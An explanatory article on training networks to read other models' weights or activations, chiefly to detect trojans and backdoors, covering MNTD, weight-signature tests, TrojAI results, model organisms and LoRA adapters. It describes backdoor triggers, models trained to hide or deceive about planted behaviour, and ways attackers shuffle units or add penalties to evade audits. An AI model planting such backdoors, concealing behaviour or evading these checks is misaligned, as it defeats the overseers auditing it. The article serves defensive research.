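# Neural networks trained to read other networks' weights or activations

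## Reader networks, target models and the problem of labels

A neural network is a mathematical function containing many adjustable numbers. Training adjusts these numbers until the function does something useful, such as naming the object in a photograph or continuing a text. The numbers then stay fixed, and anyone who has them in a file can copy, run or publish the network. Nobody chose the numbers by hand, and a person who opens the file cannot tell from it how the network will behave.

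One way to learn more about a neural network, the target model, is to train a second network, the reader, to examine it. Researchers collect many networks, or many recordings of a network's activations, and label each with the correct answer to some question. They train the reader to produce these answers, then apply it to a case where nobody knows the answer. Most of the questions come from computer security and AI safety, such as whether somebody has hidden a harmful behaviour in a model, what a language model has inferred about its user, or whether it holds information that it does not disclose.

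### Weights and activations

Suppose a network has one input x, two hidden units and one output. Unit A computes max(0, 2x − 1), unit B computes max(0, 4 − x), and the output is 3A + 5B. The six numbers that define this network are its weights: 2, −1 and 3 for unit A, and −1, 4 and 5 for unit B. Textbooks call the added constants (−1 in unit A and 4 in unit B) biases, but here they count as weights. When x = 2, unit A gives 3, unit B gives 2 and the output is 19. When x = 0, the units give 0 and 4, and the output is 20. The values of the hidden units are called activations, and they depend on the input, while the weights stay the same.

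Language models have the same two kinds of number, weights and activations, but far more of them. Nearly all are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a long vector of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token position. Each layer reads this vector and adds to it the output of an attention step, which brings in information from other positions, and the output of a small network called an MLP, which works on one position at a time. Because layers only add to the vector, its value halfway through the model is the sum of the starting vector and everything the earlier layers have added. Researchers usually take activations from around this midpoint, as Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) note in *Watch the Weights*.

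A network that reads weights takes in the whole model at once and needs no input text, while one that reads activations takes in the model's state on one particular input.

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes the basic method for building a reader that judges whole models. The defender trains a set of shadow models, some with the property in question and some without it, so the label of each is known. A feature function turns each shadow model into a list of numbers, and an ordinary classifier learns to predict the label from that list. This classifier is called a meta-classifier because its training examples are themselves networks. The feature function can copy out the model's weights or, as in Xu and colleagues' work, record its responses to chosen inputs. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) places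 such work in a wider field that treats published weights as a new kind of data.

A reader of activations can be a language model that receives the vectors and answers questions about them in words. The general task is called LatentQA. Anthropic has published work on Activation Oracles, which are readers of this kind trained on a broad mix of tasks.

### Trojans, triggers and adapters

Researchers have most often trained readers to find trojans, or backdoors: behaviour that somebody plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Xu and colleagues give the example of a traffic-sign classifier that works normally but reports a stop sign as a speed limit when it has a certain sticker on it.

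*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small language model trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly even when the user suggests a wrong city. In part of the training data, the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" and the target answer agrees with the user's mistake. The trained model follows the wrong suggestion almost every time the phrase is present. Without the phrase, it answers about 88% of questions correctly, as a clean model would. Normal testing therefore doesn't reveal the backdoor, and an examiner has almost no chance of guessing a phrase of several tokens from a vocabulary of about fifty thousand.

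A trigger can be a topic rather than a fixed string. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built a model that mentions whales whenever a prompt is about classical music.

Attackers and ordinary developers often fine-tune an existing base model, which means they train it further. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains far fewer parameters. It freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, where B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the pair holds 65,536 numbers, or 1/256 as many. Together, these pairs form a LoRA adapter, which suits a reader network well because the file contains only what the fine-tuning changed.

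### What each kind of reading can miss

A model with a dormant backdoor does much the same computation as a clean one on most inputs, so its activations on those inputs may show no sign of the backdoor. Zhong and Raghunathan demonstrated this problem with a language model that refuses harmful requests unless a trigger is present. They recorded its activations on 313 harmful prompts, with and without the trigger, and on 313 matched harmless prompts, then looked for the directions in which the activations varied most. The triggered prompts stood apart from the rest when all 313 were included, but not when only 10 were. An auditor who does not know the trigger would normally have no triggered prompts to include.

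A backdoor may be detectable without its trigger, because fine-tuning tends to change how a model processes text that has nothing to do with the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to mention whales after a trigger string, which it did on 94% of triggered prompts and none of the clean ones. They then compared it with its base model on ordinary text, which did not activate the backdoor, and ranked 72,558 candidate tokens by how strongly the comparison pointed to each. A whale word ranked first when they compared output probabilities and second in their best comparison of activations.

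An attacker can remove much of that trace. When Petrowitsch and colleagues trained the model with a penalty for assigning probability to whale words on clean prompts, the highest-ranked whale word fell to 8,582nd place in the output comparison and 368th in the activation comparison. Their best weight comparison ranked a whale word first with and without the penalty. The penalty covered the same words that the scoring looked for, so other traces of whales may have survived, and all of these results come from one model family at one size. The methods are fixed calculations rather than trained readers, but the limit also applies to trained activation readers, because they cannot recover information that their input does not contain.

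The weights must contain the backdoor in some form, since they are all there is to the model. Khilar looked for the trigger itself, using a statistic that measures how strongly a fine-tune's changes act on each token in the early layers. On the Peru model, the statistic ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 candidates, and it identified a true trigger token for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small language models. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows the statistic can defeat it, and cites cryptographic proofs that, in certain kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly instead of training on poisoned data can plant backdoors that no efficient inspection of the weights will detect.

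### One function, many lists of weights

Reading weights has its own difficulty, because different lists of weights can describe the same function. Listed unit by unit, the two-unit network's weights are (2, −1, 3, −1, 4, 5). Listing unit B first gives (−1, 4, 5, 2, −1, 3), which has a different number in every position. The output was 3A + 5B and is now 5B + 3A, which is the same for every x. At x = 2, it is still 19.

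A layer of hidden units contributes a sum with one term per unit, and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. The units can therefore be reordered, along with their weights, without changing the network's output. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out this property, called permutation symmetry, in full. According to *Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023), Robert Hecht-Nielsen pointed it out in 1990, and each hidden layer can be reordered independently of the others. A layer of 64 units has 64! possible orders, about 1.3 × 10^89, and two such layers have the square of that number.

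Units like the ones above can also be rescaled. Doubling unit A's two incoming numbers to 4 and −2 and halving its outgoing number from 3 to 1.5 leaves the function unchanged.

A reader that takes the plain list of weights as input receives a different input for each of these orders, though the correct answer is the same. It would have to learn from examples that order doesn't matter, and no training set covers 10^89 orders. Han and colleagues report that readers which ignore these symmetries often fail to generalise across architectures. Designers can build the symmetry into the reader so that order cannot affect its answer, add shuffled copies of each model to the training data, or use the target's responses to chosen inputs instead of its weights.

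Fine-tunes of one base model largely avoid the problem. They inherit its ordering of units, so a researcher can subtract one set of weights from the other entry by entry. This works only if nobody has shuffled the units. Petrowitsch and colleagues shuffled and rescaled the units in their whale model without changing its function. The whale words then fell from rank 1 to 101 in their best weight comparison, and from 28 to 2,032 in a simpler one. The results of the activation and output comparisons did not change. They advise auditors to use both families of method, since neither resists both kinds of concealment.

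### Scoring a reader

Most trojan detectors give each model a score, and researchers usually summarise the scores with the AUC. (The letters stand for "area under the curve", after a graph that is not needed to compute it.) The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Suppose three clean models score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three poisoned models score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. That makes nine pairs:

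| Poisoned score | Above 0.1? | Above 0.3? | Above 0.6? | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 0.7 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 0.9 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |

Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

The AUC measures only the ranking, and a person who has to accept or reject a model also needs a cut-off. If the same detector is run on a new family of models and every score rises by 0.5, the AUC is still 0.89. But with a cut-off of 0.5, the detector now flags all three clean models, where before it flagged only one. A good AUC on unfamiliar models therefore doesn't show that the old cut-off will work on them.

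### Where the labels come from

Every reader network learns from examples with known answers. For some properties, these answers are easy to get. Anyone can measure a model's accuracy, and a reader of activations can practise on predicting the text around the token the activation came from, as Anthropic's Activation Oracles do. But there are almost no known natural cases of hidden goals or backdoors, and a detector may need hundreds of examples. Khilar cites a detector for poisoned LoRA adapters that used 400 benign and 100 poisoned adapters for each base model. Researchers therefore plant the behaviour themselves and call the result a model organism, by analogy with fruit flies and mice in biology. Model organisms that hold a fact, goal or habit they do not reveal are planted-secret models.

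Researchers who plant a backdoor in a model can label it reliably, because they know the trigger and can check that it works. But the planted examples may not resemble the cases that matter. In Xu and colleagues' setting, the defender does not know the attacker's method, and a meta-classifier trained on one kind of trojan may have learned to recognize only that kind. Xu and colleagues also tried training on clean models alone and flagging any model that looked different, which worked well in some cases and failed in others.

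The clean examples need as much care as the poisoned ones. If every poisoned model is a fine-tune and every clean one is an untouched base model, a reader can score perfectly by detecting fine-tuning. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. For one LoRA backdoor, which switched off refusals of harmful requests, the weight comparison ranked refusal words just as high in the control, so the apparent detection showed only that fine-tuning had affected refusals.

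In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) examine how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They used seven training methods to give small language models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then applied Activation Oracles to activations from prompts unrelated to the quirk. The oracles led to the right answer 41.1% of the time on average. The figure was 16.3% for further models that had picked up a quirk by imitating the outputs of the trained ones, and 5.6% where the imitated model had learned from pairs of better and worse answers.

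Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the usual fine-tuning data is stylistically odd and leaves a signature that imitation does not pass on. Their models have only about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not carry over to large models. The spread is still hard to dismiss, because retraining one family of models on the same data in a different order changed the results little.

Other researchers have proposed requirements for a realistic planted model. *How to train your model organism* (2026) says it should show the behaviour reliably, keep its general abilities, and have outputs and activations that look natural on ordinary prompts. According to that paper, Szablewski and colleagues reported only how often the behaviour appeared. *AuditBench* (2026), a suite of models with hidden behaviours, adds that the model should resist revealing the behaviour when asked directly, arguing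 that a model that readily admits its behaviour is a poor stand-in for one that conceals it.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that the label "deceptive" is a claim about what a model believes and intends, and that researchers often cannot establish either. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may be doing so by reflex, without intending to mislead anyone. When Smith and colleagues prompted Google's Gemini to believe it was Qwen, another company's model, it held to this so firmly that they think the prompt had changed its belief, in which case its false statement was not a lie. Fine-tuning a belief into a model does not solve the problem, because researchers still have to check whether the model adopted the belief. Cases from ordinary use are at least as hard to label. Smith and colleagues accept that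 a detector trained on simple cases might generalise to strategic deception, but nobody yet has the examples needed to test this.

Evidence that readers work comes from several kinds of tests, each with its own gap. Large collections of clean and poisoned models let researchers count a reader's errors, but only on known types of trojans. Planted-secret models test whether a reader can find one specific hidden fact, but are subject to the doubts about planting. Control experiments check whether a correct answer came from the target or from the reader's own inference. Anthropic warns, for example, that an Activation Oracle might infer that a user is Irish from clues that the target had represented but never combined. Transfer experiments test readers on architectures, model families and model sizes outside their training. Researchers have also applied readers to live safety questions, where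 readers would be most useful but the correct answer is usually unknown.

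## Trojan detectors trained on collections of clean and poisoned models

Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD) is Xu and colleagues' version of the shadow-model method. The defender trains thousands of shadow models for the same task as the target, half of them with a trojan. The defender needs a small set of clean data for the task and must be able to send inputs to the target and see its outputs, but does not need the target's weights or training data.

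### Poisoned examples for an unknown attack

In most of the experiments, the defender had 2% of a dataset's training examples and the attacker had 50%, so the defender's shadow models were poor. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, clean shadow models classified 39% of the pictures correctly, compared with 61% for the clean models under test. But the shadow models don't need to be accurate, because the detector only uses them to learn what a trojan does to a network.

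Each clean shadow model starts from different random weights. For each poisoned one, a program draws an attack at random: the pixels that the trigger covers, its pattern, its transparency, the wrong label it should produce, and the share of training images to poison, from 5% to 50%. Xu and colleagues call this range of attacks the jumbo distribution, and one formula covers it. If x is a pixel's value in the original image and t its value in the trigger pattern, the poisoned pixel is

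x′ = (1 − m)x + m((1 − α)t + αx)

where m is 1 inside the trigger and 0 outside it, and α is the transparency. Outside the trigger, the pixel keeps its value. Inside it, suppose x is 0.2 and t is 0.9. An opaque trigger (α = 0) replaces the pixel with 0.9, while a transparency of 0.8 gives 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34, a much fainter change. Four draws in five produce a small square, two to five pixels on a side, somewhere in the image. The rest produce a faint overlay on the whole image. For sound recordings and electricity-meter readings, m marks a stretch of time, and for film reviews the trigger is a random phrase of one or two words.

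### Ten queries in place of the weights

MNTD reads a model's outputs, not its weights. It sends the model ten inputs, called queries, and joins the ten outputs into one list. For a model with ten classes, each output is a vector of ten confidence scores, so the list has 100 numbers. The meta-classifier, a two-layer network, uses this list to score how likely the model is to contain a trojan.

The choice of queries matters because a poisoned model behaves like a clean one on nearly every input. Xu and colleagues start with ten queries of random noise and train them together with the meta-classifier. For each shadow model, the program calculates how making each pixel of each query slightly brighter or darker would change the error in the final score, then adjusts the pixels to reduce that error. Over many repetitions, the queries become inputs to which clean and poisoned models tend to respond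 differently. This calculation runs backwards through the shadow models, so it requires their weights, which the defender has. From the target model, the defender needs only the outputs for the finished queries.

Permutation symmetry does not affect MNTD, which uses only a model's outputs, but text is harder for it than images. A word can't be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can, so for film reviews MNTD inserts its queries at the embedding layer, where the model turns words into vectors. This requires more access than an ordinary user has.

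For each dataset, Xu and colleagues trained the meta-classifier on 2,048 clean and 2,048 poisoned shadow models, then tested it on 256 clean and 256 poisoned target models for each attack. The AUC averaged just above 0.97 over nine combinations of dataset and attack. It was over 0.99 for handwritten digits and spoken commands, 0.92 and 0.95 for the two attacks on CIFAR-10, and lowest for film reviews, at 0.89. An existing method that examines the training data did better on the reviews, with an AUC of 0.96.

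Training on poisoned models accounts for much of this success. When Xu and colleagues trained the detector on clean models alone, its AUC fell from 0.998 to 0.62 for digit classifiers with a small patch as the trigger, and to 0.5 or below for film-review models. The clean-only version came close to the full one only on the electricity data.

The defender does this training only once per task. A digit-reading shadow model took about 12 seconds to train on one graphics card, so the full set of 4,096 took about 14 hours. Checking a target model then took less than 3 milliseconds. A smaller set can also work, since 128 clean and 128 poisoned shadow models gave good results on digits and CIFAR-10.

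### Attacks and architectures that MNTD had not seen

The attackers in the main experiment used square patches and faint overlays much like those in the jumbo distribution, so Xu and colleagues also tested trojans from outside it. Some used an apple, a heart, a diagonal line, a watermark or marks in the four corners as the trigger, which covered far more pixels than the training patches. The AUC on these triggers stayed between 0.97 and 1.00 on digits and between 0.89 and 0.98 on CIFAR-10. Other trojans shifted each class to the next one, so that a 3 became a 4, whereas the trigger in every training example led to one fixed wrong label. The AUC for these was at least 0.98 on three datasets. It was at least 0.92 for two attacks that do not poison the training data.

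Changing the shadow models' training data hurt detection more in one case. The AUC was still about 0.99 when the shadow models were trained on a different set of handwritten digits. But when CIFAR-10 was replaced with ten roughly matching classes hand-picked from another photograph collection, the AUC for patch triggers dropped from 0.92 to 0.83.

The most demanding of these tests used an architecture that the meta-classifier had not been trained on. Xu and colleagues trained models of six well-known image architectures to tell cats from dogs. They then trained the meta-classifier on shadow models of five architectures and tested it on the sixth, repeating this with each architecture held out. The AUCs ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. Each AUC was measured on only 32 target models. The defender had only 64 shadow models per architecture, so more training examples might raise the scores. A classifier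 that takes a fixed list of weights could not be tested this way, because a different architecture has a different number of weights.

### An outlier test that needs no training examples

Some trojans leave a mark simple enough to find without training a detector. Fields, Samragh and colleagues (2021), in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights*, examined only the last layer of image classifiers. This layer has one row of weights per class. The network scores a class by multiplying that class's row by the features from the earlier layers. In most networks, these features are never negative.

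During training, each picture of a cat raises the weights in the "cat" row in proportion to the picture's features and lowers those in the other rows. In a poisoned training set, some pictures from every class carry the trigger and the attacker's chosen label. Features from all the classes therefore raise the weights in that label's row, while only features from its own class raise the weights in an ordinary row. Fields and colleagues predicted that the chosen label's row would have an unusually high average weight.

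To test for this, they average each row and calculate Q, the gap between the highest and second-highest averages divided by the gap between the highest and the lowest. Suppose five classes have average weights of −0.02, −0.01, 0.00, 0.01 and 0.06. The gap between the top two is 0.05 and the full range is 0.08, so Q is 0.625. If the last average were 0.02, Q would be 0.01/0.04, or 0.25. Published tables list cut-offs for this test, so a user can set one without any labelled models. With eight classes, for example, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence.

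Fields and colleagues ran the test on 502 clean and 174 poisoned image classifiers and report that it detects 98% of the poisoned ones with under 4% false alarms. Those figures match their results for one kind of trigger, a small coloured polygon pasted onto the picture, where a cut-off of 0.38 missed 2% of the trojans and flagged 3.8% of the clean models. The test did worse when the trigger was an Instagram-style filter over the whole picture, but it is unclear by how much. At a false-alarm rate of 9%, the paper's text gives a miss rate of 2% and its table gives 16%. Fields and colleagues also chose the cut-offs using the scores of the models they were testing, which a defender with a single suspicious model cannot do.

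The test failed on a network that estimates people's ages. The trojan had raised the average weight of its target row, as the theory predicts, but that average had started unusually low, so the row still did not stand out. The test also relies on the trigger always leading to one class. If every class is the target for some other class, as in the trojans that turn a 3 into a 4, no single row should stand out, whereas MNTD detected these trojans well. Still, the calculation is almost instant and needs neither data nor shadow models. Both kinds of detector score lower on trojans designed to evade detection.

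### Raw weights and thousands of labels

With enough labelled models, researchers can train a classifier without first predicting how clean and poisoned models will differ. Clemens (2021) tried this in *MLDS* with 41,000 clean and 41,000 backdoored recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Volunteers lent time on about 8,000 home computers to train them. The networks all have the same shape and only 4,364 weights each. Each learned to imitate one of five simple machines that take in eight on-off signals and put out eight. In the backdoored networks, a particular sequence of three commands inverts the next three outputs.

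Clemens wrote out each network's weights as one list and trained standard classifiers on 800 clean and 800 backdoored networks per machine, keeping 200 of each for testing. The best classifier correctly identified 99% to 100% of the test networks for three of the machines, 71% for the fourth, and 55% for the fifth, which is barely better than chance. Clemens counts the fourth machine as a success, though 71% seems too low for that, and has no explanation for the poor result on the fifth, which differs little from one of the first three.

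This result is a little surprising because Clemens did nothing to align the hidden units. The most successful method on the three easy machines was naive Bayes, which can compare how widely each weight varies across networks as well as its average. Such a method would still detect a backdoor that makes weights more strongly positive or negative, even with the hidden units shuffled, though Clemens did not test whether this explains the result.

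### The linear weight classifier

Real image and language models have tens or hundreds of millions of weights, and nobody has tens of thousands of labelled copies. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) nevertheless asked whether a linear classifier, the simplest kind, could work on such models. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a fixed coefficient, adds up the results, and classifies the model as poisoned if the total is above a threshold.

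The first method tested was a cut-off on the overall size of a network's weights. A poisoned network has to react strongly to a small trigger, so its weights might be larger. In one set of image models, the weight sizes of clean and poisoned networks overlapped so much that the cut-off did no better than chance. A more flexible classifier that received the size of each tensor (one block of weights, such as a layer's matrix) separately was right 64% of the time. The sizes evidently held some information about poisoning, though not in the form that the argument predicted.

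The full method works on models of one architecture at a time:

1. Write out each model's weights as one long list, in the same order for every model. Leave out tensors whose size differs between models, such as a last layer with a different number of classes.
2. Divide each tensor by the standard deviation of its weights, so that tensors with large numbers do not dominate. If all the models are fine-tunes of one published model, subtract that reference model's weights too.
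3. Split the labelled models into a training part and a validation part, train a small classifier on each tensor alone, and see how well it does on the validation part. Repeat with other splits and keep the 25 tensors with the best average AUC.
4. Within those tensors, treat each single weight as a detector in its own right and calculate its AUC. Keep the 1,000 weights whose AUC is furthest from 0.5.
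5. Fit a logistic regression to the 1,000 weights. This is a linear classifier whose total s becomes a probability through the formula 1/(1 + e^(−s)).

In step 4, an AUC far below 0.5 is as useful as one far above it. If a weight is higher in the poisoned model in only 20% of pairs, the classifier can give it a negative coefficient and be right in 80% of them.

Step 3 reduces the serious risk of selecting weights that separate clean from poisoned models only by chance. Suppose a defender has 25 clean and 25 poisoned models with 50 million weights each, and the weights have nothing to do with the poisoning. The best 1,000 weights would still have AUCs above 0.8 or below 0.2 on those 50 models. Chance results like these from a very large tensor could crowd out a few informative weights in a small one. Huster and colleagues give the example of a normalisation layer with 64 values beside a table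 of word vectors with 20 million. Judging each tensor as a whole, on models its classifier has not seen, makes it easier for the small tensor to be selected. For the logistic regression, they also penalise large coefficients, setting the strength of the penalty by holding out a random tenth of the models 30 times.

Subtracting the reference model shifts every model's list by the same amount, so in principle it cannot make clean and poisoned models easier to separate with a linear boundary. In practice, it helped when combined with the rescaling, raising the AUC from 0.90 to 0.96 in one competition round and from 0.90 to 0.97 in another.

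### The TrojAI rounds and the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge

Most of the models in these tests come from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services. TrojAI started in 2020 and consisted of a series of challenge rounds with a public leaderboard. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) is the final account of the programme. Its test teams trained 19,264 models for the rounds, roughly half of them with trojans. The models range from networks of a few small layers to language models with 9 billion parameters. Their tasks include recognising objects, answering questions, detecting malware and steering an agent through a simulated world.

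In a typical round, the organisers publish labelled training models and keep two other sets of models secret, a test set and a holdout set. Teams submit their detectors as sealed software packages, and the US standards institute NIST runs them on the test set without an internet connection. Teams could submit about twice a day, so they could gradually tune a detector to the test set without seeing it. The organisers can use the holdout set to check for this.

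The organisers, Reese and colleagues, say they trained from random weights where practical, because this gives more varied models. Fine-tuning many models from one source made detection much easier for weight-based methods, since a Trojan detector can examine just the difference from the source. Training object detectors and language models from scratch required too much compute.

The Trojan Detection Challenge was a separate competition at NeurIPS 2022, a machine-learning conference. It had four image-classification tasks. Each task had 250 labelled models of a single architecture, and half of the models were poisoned. All the models started from random weights.

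The table compares the unsorted version of Huster and colleagues' linear classifier with the best other entry in six TrojAI rounds. The last column gives results that Reese and colleagues report for a team that trained ordinary classifiers on summary statistics of each tensor, such as its largest value, mean and singular values.

| Round | Task | Architectures | Labelled models | Linear classifier (AUC) | Best rival (AUC) | Weight statistics (AUC) |
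|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | 2 | 144 | 0.96 | 0.96 | not given |
| 11 | Image recognition | 3 | 288 | 0.99 | 0.96 | not given |
| 13 | Object detection | 3 | 121 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 14 | Simulated agents | 2 | 238 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 15 | Question answering | 3 | 120 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| 16 | Simulated agents | 2 | 222 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Apart from round 13, these are strong results for such a simple method, especially since most rival teams adapted their detectors to each round. One reservation is that Huster and colleagues entered seven versions and made this one their main entry because it was the most reliable on these rounds. But the other versions did about as well in most of them.

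A detector could have a high AUC without giving usable probabilities. TrojAI also measured cross-entropy, which penalises a detector for giving the right answer a low probability, and heavily when it is confidently wrong. Lower scores are better, and a detector that assigns every model a 50% probability of being poisoned scores 0.69. In round 16 the linear classifier ranked the models well, with an AUC of 0.89, but its cross-entropy was exactly 0.69, no better than that constant 50%. Teams had spent so much effort adjusting their probabilities to avoid the penalties that the organisers eventually made AUC the main measure.

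More complex detectors did not necessarily do better. In round 12, on detecting malicious PDF files, one team's network that takes in raw weights and ignores the order of the hidden units reached an AUC of 0.80. A detector using the standard statistics reached 0.99.

### What sorting keeps and what it loses

The linear classifier depends on each position in the list having the same meaning in every model. This is roughly true of models fine-tuned from the same source, but not of models trained from different random starts. For those, Huster and colleagues also sort the weights of each tensor from smallest to largest.

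A layer might have two inputs and two hidden units, A and B. If unit A has the weights 0.3 and −1.2, and unit B has 0.8 and 0.1, the weight tensor written as a list is (0.3, −1.2, 0.8, 0.1). Another training run might produce the same layer with the units swapped, which gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.3, −1.2). The two lists differ in every position, but sorting either one gives (−1.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8).

Sorting keeps all four values and gives each position a fixed meaning. The first is always the smallest weight and the last is the largest. In a tensor with a million weights, position 900,000 holds the 90th percentile. A linear classifier can thus learn, for instance, that poisoned models tend to have more extreme weights in a certain layer.

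Sorting removes the information about which weights belong to the same unit. Suppose unit A has the weights 0.3 and 0.8, and unit B has −1.2 and 0.1. Sorting this layer's weights gives the same list as sorting the original layer's, so no classifier can tell the two layers apart from the sorted weights. Yet the layers behave differently. If both inputs are 1, the units of the original layer receive −0.9 and 0.9, and those of the new one receive 1.1 and −1.1.

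Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how the models were initialized. The next table shows AUCs from Huster and colleagues. ResNet, MobileNet and the plain CNN are convolutional networks, and ViT is a transformer for images.

| Models | Starting point | Unsorted | Sorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, handwritten digits | random weights | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | random weights | 0.71 | 1.0 |
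| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | random weights | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| ViT, traffic signs | random weights | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| MobileNet, round 11 | published model | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| ResNet, round 11 | published model | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| ViT, round 11 | published model | 0.98 | 0.81 |

Sorting turned a weak or useless detector into a good one for three of the four kinds of model that started from random weights. For fine-tuned models, it discarded useful information. In round 15, on question answering, sorting lowered the AUC from 0.97 to 0.81. The size of the loss is uncertain, however, because the sorted and unsorted versions both scored 0.99 on the official test set for round 11.

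Random starting weights do not always defeat a classifier that relies on position. According to Huster and colleagues, the simulated agents of rounds 14 and 16 also started from random weights, yet the unsorted classifier scored 1.00 and 0.89 on them, at least as well as the sorted one. Huster and colleagues do not explain why these models were an exception.

### When the trojans differ from the training examples

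In round 13 the linear classifier performed close to chance. Huster and colleagues point out that the test models in that round came from a different distribution than the training models and had different triggers. Object detection does not explain the failure, because the same method scored 0.96 in round 10, which was also on object detection. Misaligned units do not seem to be the cause either, as the sorted version scored 0.53.

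The weights were somewhat informative, since the standard statistics reached 0.75. The winning entry reached 0.93 using trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that makes the model misbehave. Because this method looks for a trojan's effect in the model being tested, it depends less on what other poisoned models looked like.

A controlled experiment suggests that a detector can still work when only the trigger is new. Huster and colleagues trained 400 small models on Fashion MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, using two architectures and two triggers, a checkerboard and a watermark. They trained the detector on half of the clean models and all the models with one trigger, then tested it on the remaining clean models and the models with the other trigger. With sorting, the AUC was 0.83 or 1.0 for the plain network, depending on which trigger was used in training, and 0.97 or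 0.99 for the convolutional one. Without sorting, it was between 0.45 and 0.63.

The result agrees with what Xu and colleagues found when they tested MNTD on unfamiliar trigger shapes. In both experiments, though, the task, the architecture, the training procedure and usually the data stayed the same. Round 13 changed several things at once, which is probably closer to what a defender would face. Nobody has separated the effects of these changes, so it is unclear which ones the classifier could not handle. Reese and colleagues also report that moving a method between domains, such as from images to text, took the teams considerable work even when the basic idea carried over.

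### How many labelled models a detector needs

On the 2022 challenge data, the linear classifier generally needed about 50 labelled models per architecture to work well, although a few architectures needed far fewer. With sorting, 20 Fashion MNIST models were enough for an AUC above 0.95. The classifier scored 0.97 on Round 15, which supplied only about 40 models per architecture.

Round 9 provided fewer labelled models for each classifier. Its 210 language models covered three tasks and three architectures, and Huster and colleagues needed a separate classifier for each of the nine combinations, which left about 23 models for each. Many of the classifiers performed poorly. After the organisers released the secret sets, Huster and colleagues added the test models to the training data, which at least tripled it, and measured the results on the holdout set. Every classifier then had an AUC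 of at least 0.6, and the average was 0.77. The extra labels helped, but the results were still worse than in the other rounds.

Model size may explain part of the remaining difficulty. On the hardest task, question answering, the detector did worse on RoBERTa than on two less complex language models. Huster and colleagues take this as support for an existing conjecture that a trojan is less visible in a network with more capacity than its task requires, because the network can absorb it with small changes spread over many weights. The team that used weight statistics in TrojAI also found that detection became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and trigger type held fixed. They warn that a larger model also gives the classifier more numbers to learn from, so the classifier needs more labelled examples to avoid learning false patterns, and their comparison doesn't separate this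 effect from the one Huster and colleagues describe.

Both explanations suggest that detection will be harder in large language models, which also have the fewest labelled examples. TrojAI's first language-model round, in 2024, had 12 labelled models for training and 12 for testing, at about 13 gigabytes each. The second had 11 for training. The three language-model rounds included 194 of the programme's 19,264 models, or about 1%. The shortage was partly deliberate, because the organisers had been shrinking the training sets to encourage methods that need very few examples, but cost also contributed. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models with a good reference set and weakens considerably on large ones, and that trigger inversion was arguably more successful as models grew. They regard trojans in large language models as an unsolved problem.

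They also found that clean models, which nobody has tampered with, can still learn false shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker can sometimes exploit these much like a planted trigger. A detector that flags such a model is wrong according to the labels, but it may have found a real weakness.

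## Reading the adapters of fine-tuned language models

Few labelled language models are available, and TrojAI's language-model rounds offered only about a dozen. Labelled LoRA adapters are cheap to make. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained more than 40,000 of them for *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, using models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and each cost less than three cents in computing time.

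An adapter also gives a reader less to search through, because it leaves out the billions of weights that produce grammar and general knowledge. Adapters for the same base model share its ordering of hidden units, as other fine-tunes of it do. Different matrices can still encode the same update, because the update to each weight matrix is the product BA, which doesn't change if B is doubled and A is halved. Detectors can avoid this ambiguity by reading BA instead of the two separate matrices.

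People share adapters on public sites such as Hugging Face, which hosts hundreds of thousands of them, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026). Someone who downloads an adapter gets its weights but usually can't check its training data, so there is a practical need for networks that can read the weights.

### Twenty numbers per adapter

*Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone* (Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina et al., 2026) presents a detector that reduces each adapter to 20 numbers. These are five statistics of the adapter's update to each of the four attention matrices, called projections, in one layer of the model. The query and key projections determine which positions a token takes information from, the value projection determines what information it takes, and the output projection writes the result to the residual stream.

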